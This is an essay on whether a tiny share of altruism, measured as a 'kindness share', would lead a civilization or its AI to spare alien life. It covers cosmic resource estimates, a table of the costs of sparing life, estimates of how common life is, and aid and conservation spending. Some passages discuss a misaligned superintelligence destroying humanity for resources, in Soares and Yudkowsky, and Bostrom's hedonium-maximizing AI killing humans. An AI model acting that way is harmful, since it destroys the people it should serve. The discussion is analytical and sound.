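# Would a Small Share of Human Altruism Be Enough to Spare Alien Life?

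## What is the argument that a little kindness would be enough?

If humans or their machines ever settle other star systems, some of those systems may already hold life. A civilization with mature AI, meaning machines that can do nearly all the work of running and expanding it, could turn such a system's star and planets into energy, computers and homes for its own people, or it could leave them alone. One argument, developed mostly by people who write about AI and the very long-term future, is that the life there would be safe even if the newcomers cared about it very little. Leaving it alone would mean giving up a minute part of what they own, and people make sacrifices that small for all sorts of things they hardly care about.

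"Life" here means either a biosphere or a civilization. A biosphere is all the life on a world, which may be only microbes. A civilization is a society of beings who have preferences about their own future. Sparing either one means letting it survive and continue on its own course. What the newcomers give up by sparing it depends on how much they must leave to it (a planet, a sun, room to grow), which is a separate question.

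### How much there is to own

The argument depends on the size of the reachable universe, which consists of the galaxies that ships leaving now could ever reach. The expansion of space is speeding up, so most of the galaxies we can see are receding too fast for anything that leaves today to catch them. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years for a signal travelling at light speed. Less than 5% of the galaxies we can currently observe are within that distance, but that is still about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* gives a similar figure of about 2 × 10²¹ stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass.

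Ships travel more slowly than signals, so they can reach fewer galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that probes could reach 4.13 billion galaxies if launched at 99% of light speed and 116 million if launched at half of it. Their totals are lower than Ord's partly because they counted only bright galaxies. In their scheme, machines take the planet Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, then launch probes that each carry a replicator, a device that builds copies of itself and everything else it needs on arrival. With a 30-gram replicator, sending probes to every reachable galaxy would take about six hours of the Sun's output in the most energy-intensive of their cases. If the replicator has to weigh 500 tons, the energy needed rises to as much as 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still little for a civilization that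 plans in billions of years.

All these limits assume the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, in which the dark energy that accelerates the universe's expansion keeps a constant density. That assumption may be wrong. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) reports evidence, at more than three standard deviations, that dark energy is changing over time. Ord found that if the expansion keeps accelerating in a slightly different way, the reachable universe stays finite and the results stay roughly the same. If the acceleration stops, the limit on reachable galaxies disappears. Only a third possibility, in which dark energy eventually tears apart galaxies and even atoms, might leave a civilization with much less to share, because it would have much less time to collect anything.

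### What an AI would inherit

Humans would find such journeys very hard, so an AI would probably go instead. If it were misaligned, meaning its goals differed from what humans want, it might treat aliens better than people would, or far worse. A human-aligned AI would protect aliens only as far as human values called for it.

In an online forum debate about the welfare of AI systems, one participant imagined an AI that discovers a planet with an intelligent alien species while piloting a ship in deep space, and wanted the AI to value the aliens' lives and avoid harming them. Another participant wanted the same behaviour but explained it differently. For this second participant, an aligned AI has a single final goal, the collective well-being of humans. It does not need to enjoy ice cream, only to want people to have some, and it is good to other creatures because people want it to be. This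 second participant called this loaned moral weight. If people are fond of goldfish, the AI looks after goldfish, but if people later decide that they prefer cats, the goldfish lose that care.

The first participant defined alignment differently. But on either definition, the aliens' safety depends on what humans value, and a careful, intelligent machine will not make up for a lack of human concern.

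The same writer then made the aliens dangerous. A swarm of some 10³³ simulated minds asks the ship for the location of its makers' home world, so that they can strip it for materials. The writer thought the AI should refuse and destroy itself, because the aliens have forfeited the loan. The argument doesn't cover this case, because it concerns weak agents, which have preferences but no power to reward or punish those who decide their fate. Humans would have reasons other than kindness to act if a species could invade Earth.

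### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Leaving inhabited star systems alone costs a tiny fraction of all the resources the civilization could have.
2. People would give up more than that fraction for the sake of weak agents.
3. Caring of this kind turns into spending, so that people who care a little do in fact give up a little.
4. The civilization's method of collective decision lets the concern count, even if many of its members do not share it.
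5. Those who care want the aliens left alone.
6. The concern lasts until the ships arrive, and for as long afterwards as the aliens depend on it.

If all six premises hold, the newcomers spare the aliens. Let *c* be the share of everything the civilization could own that sparing the aliens would require, and *k* the share its people would give up for weak agents. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that *k* > *c*, and the other four imply that this is enough for the aliens to be spared.

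Most of the attention has gone to the inequality, but much of the trouble is in the other four. Someone with linear values, for whom each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last, may care a little about aliens and still never spend anything on them, because another star system's worth of whatever they care about most always looks better. With diminishing returns, where each further unit is worth less than the last, the billionth galaxy adds so little that even a weak wish to spare aliens can outweigh it. Other people hold a side constraint, a rule such as "do not kill them" that limits what they may do and is not weighed against their goals. The same slight concern could therefore lead to quite different behaviour. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the sceptical point by noting that Bernard Arnault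 has $170 billion and will not send you $77.18 of it.

The fourth premise is about aggregation, which means any method of turning many people's differing wishes into one decision, such as voting, adding up utilities, dividing resources or bargaining. A minority that cares about aliens could lose every vote and still do well in a bargain. The sixth premise is about extrapolated volition, which is what someone would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A civilization with billions of years ahead of it has time for a lot of thinking, which could weaken its present sympathies as well as strengthen them.

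Any one of the six can fail while the other five hold, so each needs a test of its own.

### Kindness as a share of resources

In a series of forum comments in 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the measure used in the second premise. He used "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist, though he granted that it was not a great term. He informally measured an agent's kindness by the fraction of its resources that it would allocate to helping weak agents get what they want. That fraction is the kindness share, and a person, a society or an AI can have one.

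Christiano offered two other ways to think about the quantity. One is how much weight the agent gives this part of its preferences relative to the rest. The other treats the agent as a small economy of competing parts and considers what fraction of them are kind. He treated these as roughly interchangeable, but they need not be, since an agent can give a goal some weight and still devote no resources to it, a possibility premise 3 has to rule out.

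He claimed that humans would collectively allocate much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weak agents. He called this safe to say but gave no spending figures, so for now it is an educated guess. Using cows as his example, he thought that people care slightly whether cows get what they want, and that people kill cows because it meaningfully serves some other goal but would not do so for an arbitrarily insignificant reason.

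Christiano restricted the claim to tiny levels of kindness, enough for a trivial effort on behalf of a weak species but not for big sacrifices. The claim is therefore compatible with nearly everything discouraging about how humans treat animals, because giving up meat is a real sacrifice for people who like it, and the claim covers only trivial efforts. But if sparing aliens required even a moderate sacrifice, kindness of this sort would not protect them.

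The definition also leaves out microbes, which have no preferences to respect, so a kindness share does not cover a lifeless-looking world with bacteria under the ice. Protecting that world would require a related motive, such as the wish to preserve nature. The definition also favours beings who already exist. Someone who gives existing creatures no priority over the happier ones that could replace them might count as very benevolent and still have a kindness share of zero. Christiano thought this attitude was typical of utilitarians and rare among everyone else.

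### A dispute about AI, with aliens as the test case

Christiano was mainly concerned with whether an AI would spare humans, not aliens. Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, had argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI truly indifferent to humans would destroy them, because the biosphere contains usable energy, the Sun contains much more, and a humanity that has built one superintelligence might build a rival. Christiano replied that Soares should quantify this. His own guess was that killing humans would gain an AI something like a billionth to a trillionth more resources, so little that "even tiny preferences one way or the other" would settle the matter. He added that most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources, which he put at about $100 a year for all of humanity, on many goals, including preserving the environment, helping aliens,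 treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods that people are pretty sure do not exist.

The phrase "one way or the other" matters because when sparing the aliens takes almost no resources, a slight dislike decides the outcome as easily as a slight fondness. The resource motive for removing them is gone, but some of the small preferences that remain might favor removing them for the sake of tidiness.

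The test case then became humans meeting aliens, because humans would hold the power and people could consult their own wishes. Christiano imagined a weaker species, very alien but able to communicate, whose members wonder before the humans arrive whether they are about to die. One hopes that the humans care a tiny bit and will let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another expects the humans to have strong opinions about how alien society should look, and to impose a transformation about as bad as murder. Christiano sided with the hopeful one. Soares guessed that humans would sooner teach a fledgling alien species the meaning of friendship than simply fulfil its desires. Objections like this are the reason for the fifth premise.

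The two cases share a structure, but the alien one is easier in one respect because it doesn't require inferring AI kindness from human kindness. Christiano had to make that inference from the only intelligent species anyone has observed to machines that arise by a different process. If aliens face a human-aligned AI, the argument only requires humans to be about as kind as he supposed.

Christiano kept acausal trade out of the discussion of kindness. Acausal trade is cooperation between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other would do in return. It might give even a selfish civilization some reason to treat the weak well, in the hope that stronger parties elsewhere do the same. But that reason depends on others being able to repay, so it does not show that a little kindness is enough.

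### Earlier versions

Parts of the argument are older than the dispute. *Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) describes two ways a good future could come about. In one, people want the best for themselves and bargain their way to a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people have altruistic values and use their influence to build such a world. The paper gives more weight to the second, and Christiano estimated that altruists would account for most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. The paper already pictures a future divided among people with different values, but it concerns how much good a small share can do, whereas the case for sparing aliens depends on how little everyone else would have to give up. Christiano also expected altruism to become a large force rather than stay a slight one.

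*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* comes closer. It starts from the premise that humans are "generally not evil, just lazy". It argues that people will make some small effort to reduce suffering and technology keeps lowering the effort required, so suffering should decline. In the notation above, *k* stays small while *c* falls below it. The post's author was initially pessimistic because US farms raise and kill roughly ten billion land animals for food each year. MacAskill (2025) has since taken up the wider question of whether most people will aim at the good at all, in "Convergence and Compromise", an essay in *Better Futures*.

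The clearest early statement that compromise sacrifices little when the universe is so large is in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagined an AI that does whatever is morally right, and supposed that maximizing pleasure is right. The AI would convert everything in reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. It would probably kill all humans, since human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so in this example humans are the ones who need sparing. Bostrom's compromise was to set aside one galaxy, the Milky Way, for humans and let the AI have the other hundred billion. The good it achieved would be nearly as great "in fractional terms". With Ord's later count, the human share would be one galaxy in 20 billion, which hardly changes the point.

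Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objected to measuring the loss as a fraction of the universe. The rest of the universe is the same under both options, so the comparison should count only the Milky Way, where the choice might be between 10²⁴ thriving beings and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He suggested that calling the loss small because of all the other galaxies is like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people remain alive.

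This seems right against anyone with linear values. "Tiny" in the first premise means tiny relative to the owner's wealth, and a person who counts lives will see a whole star system as an enormous thing to give away. But Bostrom was asking what a morally serious person could prefer, while the argument about aliens depends only on what people would actually do, and plenty of people think in fractions of what they have. Häggström admitted in a footnote that he shared the intuitive preference for keeping the Milky Way, and might even be persuaded by the argument he had just condemned.

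## How much would it cost to leave alien life alone?

The price of sparing alien life depends on two quantities: the fraction of star systems that hold life, *f*, and the share of each such system that the newcomers have to give up, *s*. If star systems are worth about the same to them, the cost as a share of everything they could own is roughly

*c* ≈ *f* × *s*.

So if one system in a thousand holds life and the newcomers give up half of each, they lose one part in two thousand.

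This formula does not include the number of galaxies. If life is equally common everywhere, a universe twice as large has twice as much to own but also twice as many inhabited worlds to leave alone. Slower ships make no difference either. Ord points out that ships limited to 10% of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter that ships near light speed could, but the inhabited share of that matter would be the same. The 20 billion reachable galaxies therefore support the argument less than they seem to. They help when the number of things to spare is fixed, like the one humanity in Bostrom's example.

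### How much of each system to leave

Suppose the newcomers surround a star with solar collectors and leave a gap, so that daylight still reaches one inhabited planet. Yudkowsky gives the cost of such a gap for Earth in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, and it is easy to check. Sunlight spreads in all directions, so at Earth's distance *d* it covers a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth catches a disc of it with area π*R*², where *R* is the planet's radius. The fraction is

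*R*² / 4*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in two billion. Ord's power figures give nearly the same answer, since 2 × 10¹⁷ watts reach Earth out of the Sun's 4 × 10²⁶. The builders would also have to send their waste heat in some other direction, or they would cook the planet they were trying to spare.

A lower figure is possible. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that 800 gigawatts, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, would keep everyone alive. But that is roughly the power needed to feed eight billion people in storage. It leaves nothing for forests or oceans, and keeping people alive this way hardly counts as letting life continue on its own course.

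This assumes that the newcomers want the star for its light, but they may want its matter more. According to Ord, a star radiates less than 0.1% of its mass as light, whereas matter dropped into a black hole turns 5.7% of its mass into light on the way in. A civilization that could do this might prefer to take the star apart, and then a gap in the collectors would no longer light the planet. The civilization could still light it with lamps. Supplying 2 × 10¹⁷ watts for five billion years at black-hole efficiency would use about 6 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of matter, or a millionth of the mass of the Earth.

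For newcomers of this kind, the planet itself is the expensive part. Earth has about 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's mass, so as a share of the system its matter costs over 6,000 times as much as its sunlight. (Whether a biosphere living under somebody else's lamps has really been left alone is another matter.)

Many people would say that sparing a world means leaving its star too, which makes *s* equal to 1. For a patient civilization, *s* could be much smaller. Ord suggests that the best time to run computers may be more than a trillion years from now, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy when the universe is colder. The Sun will burn for only about five billion more years, and nearly all its mass will still exist afterwards. Newcomers who planned that far ahead could leave an inhabited system alone until its star died and then collect the remains, losing less than a thousandth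 of the star's mass. Waiting would not reduce *s* if the newcomers were in a hurry, or if the inhabitants were still around and wanted the remains.

The newcomers might also keep clear of the neighbouring stars, to leave a civilization room to expand. About 2,000 stars lie within 50 light years of the Sun, so a reserve with that radius makes *s* about 2,000. The most generous policy would leave a civilization everything it would have settled on its own, which might be around 10¹⁴ stars.

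The table multiplies these shares by three values of *f*. Life in one system in ten would mean that microbes are common throughout the universe. One in 10¹¹ is roughly one civilization per galaxy the size of the Milky Way, and one in 10¹⁴ is close to a published estimate, discussed below, for civilizations that spread between galaxies.

| What the newcomers leave | *s* | Cost if *f* = 0.1 | Cost if *f* = 10⁻¹¹ | Cost if *f* = 10⁻¹⁴ |
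|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planet's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 4.5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| The planet's matter | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| The whole system until its star dies | under 10⁻³ | under 10⁻⁴ | under 10⁻¹⁴ | under 10⁻¹⁷ |
| The whole system for good | 1 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Every star within 50 light years | 2,000 | everything | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
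| Everything it would have settled | 10¹⁴ | everything | everything | most of it |

"Everything" means that *f* × *s* is far above one, so the reserves overlap and leave almost no gaps. When it equals one, randomly placed reserves still cover about 63% of the whole.

In the column for *f* = 0.1, the share of resources given up depends heavily on what "leave alone" means. Leaving the microbes only their planets' sunlight would take 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of all resources. Leaving the same microbes their whole systems would take a tenth, about two billion times as much and far more than the trivial effort Christiano had in mind.

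### How common is life?

Nobody knows *f*. Earth is the only planet known to have life, and life seems to have started here soon after the oceans formed, which suggests that it starts easily. But intelligence then took about four billion years to evolve, and the brightening Sun may end the biosphere in another 0.9 billion years. If intelligence usually takes that long, it can evolve only on planets where life started early, so we would see an early start on Earth even if life normally starts late or not at all.

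Kipping (2025) tried to allow for this in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* by comparing two hypotheses, that abiogenesis (the origin of life from lifeless matter) is fast or slow relative to the lifespan of Earth's biosphere. In the case that applies here, the odds in favour of "fast" are at least *T* / 2*t*, where *T* is that lifespan, about 5.3 billion years, and *t* is the time before the first evidence of life. Fossils from 3.7 billion years ago put *t* at about 0.7 billion years, which gives minimum odds of 3.8 to 1. Carbon isotopes from 4.1 billion years ago raise the minimum to 8.7 to 1. A recent study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, which raises it to 13 to 1, above the 10 to 1 that statisticians usually call strong evidence.

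Kipping adds that the new date may prove wrong under scrutiny, and warns that Earth-like conditions could be extremely rare. Their rarity is the bigger problem for estimating how much we would give up by leaving alien life alone, because life might start quickly on every Earth-like planet and still be present in only one system in a million.

Other researchers doubt that the early start shows even this much. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) cites an analysis by Spiegel and Turner in which estimates of how likely life is to begin depend mostly on what one assumed before looking at Earth, so the evidence fits both a near-certain origin of life and an astronomically unlikely one. By this account, Kipping's earlier work reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Part of the disagreement may be about which facts count as known beforehand and which count as data. *On the foundations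 of anthropic reasoning* (2026) finds two results on life's early start compatible because they differ only in that choice.

Some more optimistic researchers reject the idea that our own existence spoils the evidence. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) argues that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it began. Starting from equal odds for fast and slow, the paper calculates a probability above 0.91 that life starts quickly on Earth-like planets. The physicist Daniel Whitmire makes the argument with a coin that has come up heads many times in a row. The run is still evidence about whether the coin is fair, even though it has already happened.

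The coin analogy works only up to a point, because the person examining a coin would still exist if it had come up tails, but nobody is around to examine the planets where life failed to start. Ord notes that the universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and if it is large enough, somebody somewhere will find that life began on their planet, even if that was very unlikely. So I would not want to base a cost estimate on 0.91.

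Telescopes and rovers have not settled the matter. Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, reports that the molecules could come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and that we can only find out which by bringing samples back to Earth. *The First Remotely Detected Biosignature May Not Be the Most Common* (2026) finds methane on K2-18b, the best-known candidate outside the solar system, but no statistically convincing evidence for the sulfur gases that might point to life. We would learn little about *f* even from a firm detection, since the first inhabited planet we find will probably be unusually easy to see.

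Finding nothing would help somewhat more. NASA plans a space telescope, the Habitable Worlds Observatory, that could look for life on about 25 rocky planets. According to *Habitable Worlds Observatory Living Worlds Working Group* (2026), finding no signs of life on any of the 25 would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of such planets nearby have visible signs of life, the first upper limit of its kind. Angerhausen, Balbi and Kovačević (2025) calculated in *What if we find nothing?* that reaching the same limit with 99.9% confidence would require observing about 80 planets. So even if the search found nothing, there could still be life on almost one candidate planet in ten, plus any amount of it under ice where telescopes cannot see it. That is not far from the expensive column of the table.

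### Rare civilizations

Civilizations must be rarer than microbes, but estimates of how much rarer differ by tens of orders of magnitude. Most start from the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by several fractions (stars with planets, planets with life, and so on) and by how long a civilization sends out signals. In 2018, Anders Sandberg and colleagues used a wide range of values for every factor and found a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe.

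Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, think this is too pessimistic. If the equation predicts *n* civilizations in the observable universe, counting ours, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% when *n* is less than 0.051, so they exclude every smaller value as inconsistent with our existence. In their rerun of the 2018 model, the share of cases with fewer than one expected civilization drops from 26% to 2.4%.

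The calculation relies on Whitmire's reasoning, so it won't persuade anyone who wasn't persuaded by the coin example. It also supports the existence of others less strongly than it seems to. If *n* is exactly 1, the chance that anyone else exists is only 42%, and that covers the whole observable universe, most of which our ships could never reach.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) start from the idea that life must pass several very unlikely "hard steps" before it produces a civilization. With *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all grows as the *n*th power of the time available. Most civilizations ought therefore to appear much later than now, on planets that last much longer than Earth, which makes humanity look strangely early. They propose that "loud" civilizations, which expand fast and visibly change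 the space they occupy, will soon fill the universe, and that no new civilization can arise in space that is already taken.

The model has three parameters. The number of hard steps is estimated from Earth's history, and the birth rate from the assumption that our date is a typical one for a loud civilization to begin. The expansion speed is inferred from the fact that we see no alien civilizations in the sky. Slow expanders would be visible from here, so loud civilizations probably travel at more than half the speed of light. On these estimates, loud civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, each will end up with between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

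That is a lot to infer from one planet and no sign of aliens, and the inference depends heavily on the assumption that our date is typical. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a 2023 comment in which Ord thought it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

Loud civilizations would change the calculation, even though they are not weak agents themselves. If others claim most of the universe first, humanity's share shrinks from 20 billion galaxies to perhaps a few million. Most of those are small, since Hanson and colleagues count an average galaxy as 10⁸ stars and the Milky Way as a thousand average galaxies. Sparing evenly spread microbes would still take the same fraction of humanity's share. But giving away one galaxy, which is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total by Ord's count, could take as much as one part in 100,000.

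The civilizations that need sparing are the quiet ones, and in this model they are scarce too. There must be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every loud one before we should expect that even one other has ever existed in our galaxy. The ratio must exceed ten million before we should expect one to be active today, if each lasts a million years. If there were one civilization for every galaxy like ours, newcomers could leave each a generous reserve, 50 light years in radius, by giving up only 2 × 10⁻⁸ of all resources.

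### Room to grow

Sparing alien life's future would mean giving up much more. A young civilization that human ships come across might otherwise have become a loud one, and the model allows a rough estimate of what it would have owned. Loud civilizations arise about once per million average galaxies, or once per 10¹⁴ stars. Each ends up with 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, which is 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁵ stars. Multiplying the frequency by the territory gives a share somewhere around one, so leaving these civilizations all they would have owned would mean giving up roughly every star humans could otherwise take.

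If civilizations would eventually fill all of space, their territories add up to all of space, whether there are a hundred of them or a billion. The rarer they are, the more room each would have had. If they are rare, we could spare their homes by giving up little space, but sparing what they might have become would take as much space as if they were common.

Humanity would probably have to give up less than this. In the model, most quiet civilizations would never have expanded. Late starters can also reach less. By Ord's figures, about 80% of the galaxies reachable today would be out of reach for a civilization that set out ten billion years from now. And few people would say that a latecomer is owed everything it could have taken from an empty universe. If there were one civilization per million galaxies, giving each an average galaxy would take a millionth of the total. If there were only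 one such civilization within reach, its galaxy would be 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total, about the same share as the sunlight for every microbial world when one system in ten has microbes.

Ord also suggests that finding life might change what the newcomers want. People who had set out to fill a barren universe might turn to exploration and stewardship instead. If they would rather study a living system than use it, they would give up very little by leaving it alone.

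### The cost of a dangerous neighbour

The calculation so far leaves out the risk that a spared civilization later does harm. Suppose it has a probability *p* of eventually taking or destroying a share *L* of what the newcomers own. The expected loss is *p* × *L*, which can easily far exceed all the other costs. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 1% of everything is an expected loss of 10⁻⁸, over 200 times the entire sunlight cost in the *f* = 0.1 column.

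A civilization confined to its planet's sunlight poses little military threat, because its neighbours could draw on two billion times as much power from the same star. The worry is that it might escape. If a 30-gram replicator is enough to found a settlement, as in the most favourable of Armstrong and Sandberg's cases, a civilization with a planet's worth of sunlight has enough energy to launch a great many of them, and the guards would have to stop every one for billions of years.

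If the newcomers have already settled the surrounding stars, confining a native civilization to its home would probably take little extra energy, because they would already have machines nearby. Guarding the natives would let the newcomers set aside less room for them to grow, but a civilization that can never leave home is free to continue on its own course only in a limited sense. Its home would be closer to a reservation. Microbes would need less watching, but Earth's evolved into us over four billion years, so microbes left alone for long enough may also give the newcomers a neighboring civilization.

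The formula also spreads the loss over everyone. If each group of settlers owns only the systems it reaches, the group that finds life loses a whole system, or most of its property, while the others lose nothing. A loss of 10⁻¹¹ for the civilization as a whole is therefore much larger for that group, unless the others compensate it.

### When sparing is cheap

A kindness share *k* is enough for a given level of sparing if the fraction of systems with life, *f*, is no more than *k* / *s*. At Christiano's millionth, humans could leave sunlight for an inhabited planet in every system in the universe, with plenty to spare. They could leave the planets' matter if fewer than one system in three had life. They could leave whole systems alone permanently only if fewer than one in a million had life, or one in a thousand if they could wait and collect the stars once they were dead. For 50-light-year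 reserves, the limit is one in two billion. Civilizations are very likely rarer than that, but microbes may well be more common.

Guards and risk add to these figures. A share of a millionth would not be enough to leave civilizations all the room they would have taken, and neither would a tenth.

The answer also depends heavily on *k*. Christiano's more cautious figure was a trillionth. At that level of kindness, even leaving a gap in the solar collectors would give up too much unless fewer than about one system in 450 has life.

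## How much do people give up for beings who can give nothing back?

Christiano gave no figures for his claim that humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on weak agents. Nobody measures kindness directly, but governments and charities publish figures for several closely related things. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) gives world output in 2025 as $118.35 trillion. A millionth of that is about $118 million, and a billionth is about $118,000. Output is an imperfect stand-in for "resources", which also include land and accumulated wealth, but it allows a rough comparison.

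### Aid, charity and conservation

The governments of the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in foreign aid in 2025, according to the OECD (2026), which keeps the official count. That is 0.26% of the donors' combined national income and about 0.15% of world output. The share of world output is nearly 1,500 times Christiano's millionth.

Aid also had its worst year on record in 2025, falling by 23.1% after inflation. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, and the OECD expects total aid to drop another 5.8% in 2026. So this sort of generosity can shrink quickly when politics turns against it. But even if aid kept falling by 23.1% a year while world output stayed the same, it would take about 28 years to reach a millionth of that output.

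Private giving is larger as a share of income. The Charities Aid Foundation, a British charity, surveyed more than 60,000 people in 105 countries. *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026) reports that 61% of them gave money in 2025, down from 64% the year before, and that people gave 1% of their income on average. These figures rely on people's own reports, which may overstate how much they give. Africans gave 1.6% and Europeans 0.6%, which gives reason to doubt that people become kinder simply because they become richer.

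Most of that money does not go to distant strangers. CAF found that about 23% of people gave for religious reasons and 36% gave directly to people in need, some of whom were presumably neighbours or acquaintances. Civil Society's *UK drops to 75th most generous country in CAF rankings* reports from the same survey that an average of 14% of donations went to international charities and 45% to local ones. Multiplying that 14% by the average 1% of income donated gives roughly 0.14% of income for people abroad, close to the share that goes to official aid.

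*State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), has the broadest count of spending on nature. It estimates that $220 billion went to "nature-based solutions" in 2023. This includes much besides conservation, such as $66.3 billion of public money for sustainable farming, forestry and fishing and $15.1 billion for wastewater. The part closest to ordinary conservation is the $82.2 billion that governments spent at home on biodiversity and landscapes. That figure is also an estimate, because UNEP takes broad budget categories and assumes that a fixed share of each, the same in every country, helps nature.

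American donors gave $24.57 billion to environmental and animal groups in 2025, about 4% of all charitable giving, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*. They gave $33.02 billion to international causes and $151.58 billion to religion.

The table divides each amount by world output in the same year.

| Spending | Year | Amount | Multiple of one millionth | Multiple of one billionth |
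|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-based solutions, worldwide | 2023 | $220 billion | 2,050 | 2.05 million |
| Foreign aid | 2025 | $174.3 billion | 1,470 | 1.47 million |
| Public spending on biodiversity and landscapes | 2023 | $82.2 billion | 770 | 770,000 |
| US gifts to international causes | 2025 | $33.0 billion | 280 | 280,000 |
| US gifts to the environment and animals | 2025 | $24.6 billion | 210 | 210,000 |
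| Humanitarian aid from donor governments | 2025 | $15.5 billion | 130 | 130,000 |
| Official finance for nature in poorer countries | 2023 | $6.8 billion | 63 | 63,000 |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. But every row is well above a millionth, including two that cover donors in only one country. If all this spending is kindness, Christiano was being cautious.

### How much of it is kindness?

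A good deal of foreign aid isn't altruism, or not only altruism. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) shows that donor governments spent $23.0 billion of their aid, 13.2% of the total, on refugees inside their own borders. Ukraine received $44.9 billion, including aid from the European Union's institutions, while all the world's least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since $20.4 billion of Ukraine's money came through a loan scheme. Ukraine needed the help, but its European donors also had their own security to consider. When the chair of the OECD's aid committee pleaded with donors to reverse their cuts, one of his reasons was "longer-term global security".

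Foreign governments can also give their donors trade, votes and alliances in return, so they are not quite weak agents. People benefit from nature too. Forests hold soil in place and keep rivers clean, and UNEP's definition of a nature-based solution includes benefits to human well-being. Over $7 billion of the private money in UNEP's total went to biodiversity offsets, which developers fund to make up for damage from their own projects.

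These discounts would have to be enormous to matter. If 99% of foreign aid were self-interest, the remaining 1% would still be about 15 millionths of world output. Humanitarian aid, which feeds and shelters people in emergencies, is probably less self-interested, and it amounts to 130 millionths. By the earlier arithmetic, a civilization giving up that share of its resources could permanently leave whole inhabited systems alone if fewer than about one system in 7,700 had life.

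More seriously, almost none of this money measures what Christiano defined, giving existing weak agents what they want. Aid goes to other humans. Conservation mostly protects species and landscapes, sometimes by harming individual animals. New Zealand, for example, is trying to kill every rat, stoat and possum in the country to protect its native birds. Someone who approves of that might be very protective of an alien biosphere but indifferent to the individual creatures in it. Donations to animal charities would be better evidence, since donors don't expect the animals to repay them, but the American figures combine those charities with environmental groups.

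The evidence is strongest for two motives that are similar to concern for aliens but not the same. People pay to help humans they will never meet, and they pay to keep wild places wild. An alien civilization would be a bit like both those strangers and those places, and the argument works only if at least one of the two motives would extend to aliens.

### When somebody wants the land

Donating to a good cause is also different from choosing not to exploit something. A person can give $100 to a rainforest charity and still own shares in a mining company that clears rainforest. Sparing aliens would mean leaving valuable resources untouched, and the closest example on Earth is land that people have agreed not to use.

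According to a 2024 United Nations count, protected or conserved areas covered about 17.6% of the world's land and inland waters, though many of them allow some use. But governments tend to protect land they didn't much want for other uses. In 2009, Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff compared the location of protected areas in 147 countries and found that most countries favoured high, steep land far from roads and cities. Conservationists regard this as a failing, because the richest habitats are often elsewhere. It is mildly encouraging for the argument about aliens, which is only that people spare things when doing so requires very little sacrifice.

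A closer case is the treatment of isolated peoples, who live without regular contact with the outside world and mostly resist it. Like the aliens in the argument, they are weak agents, and the states around them could easily take their land. Outsiders have often killed them unintentionally by bringing diseases to which they had no immunity.

Under one of the strictest rules, India bars outsiders from coming within five nautical miles of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal. The government used to send expeditions with coconuts and other gifts, but stopped in the 1990s. In 2018 the islanders killed an American missionary who had landed illegally. The police arrested the fishermen who had taken him there, but never went ashore to arrest an islander or recover the body. Another American landed in 2025, left a coconut and a can of cola on the beach, and was arrested when he returned from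 the island.

The rule has held fairly well, and India gives up little to keep it. The island covers about 60 square kilometres, or 0.0018% of India's land, and the main expense is patrols. The island has no known oil or gold, so we can't tell from this case what India would do if there were some.

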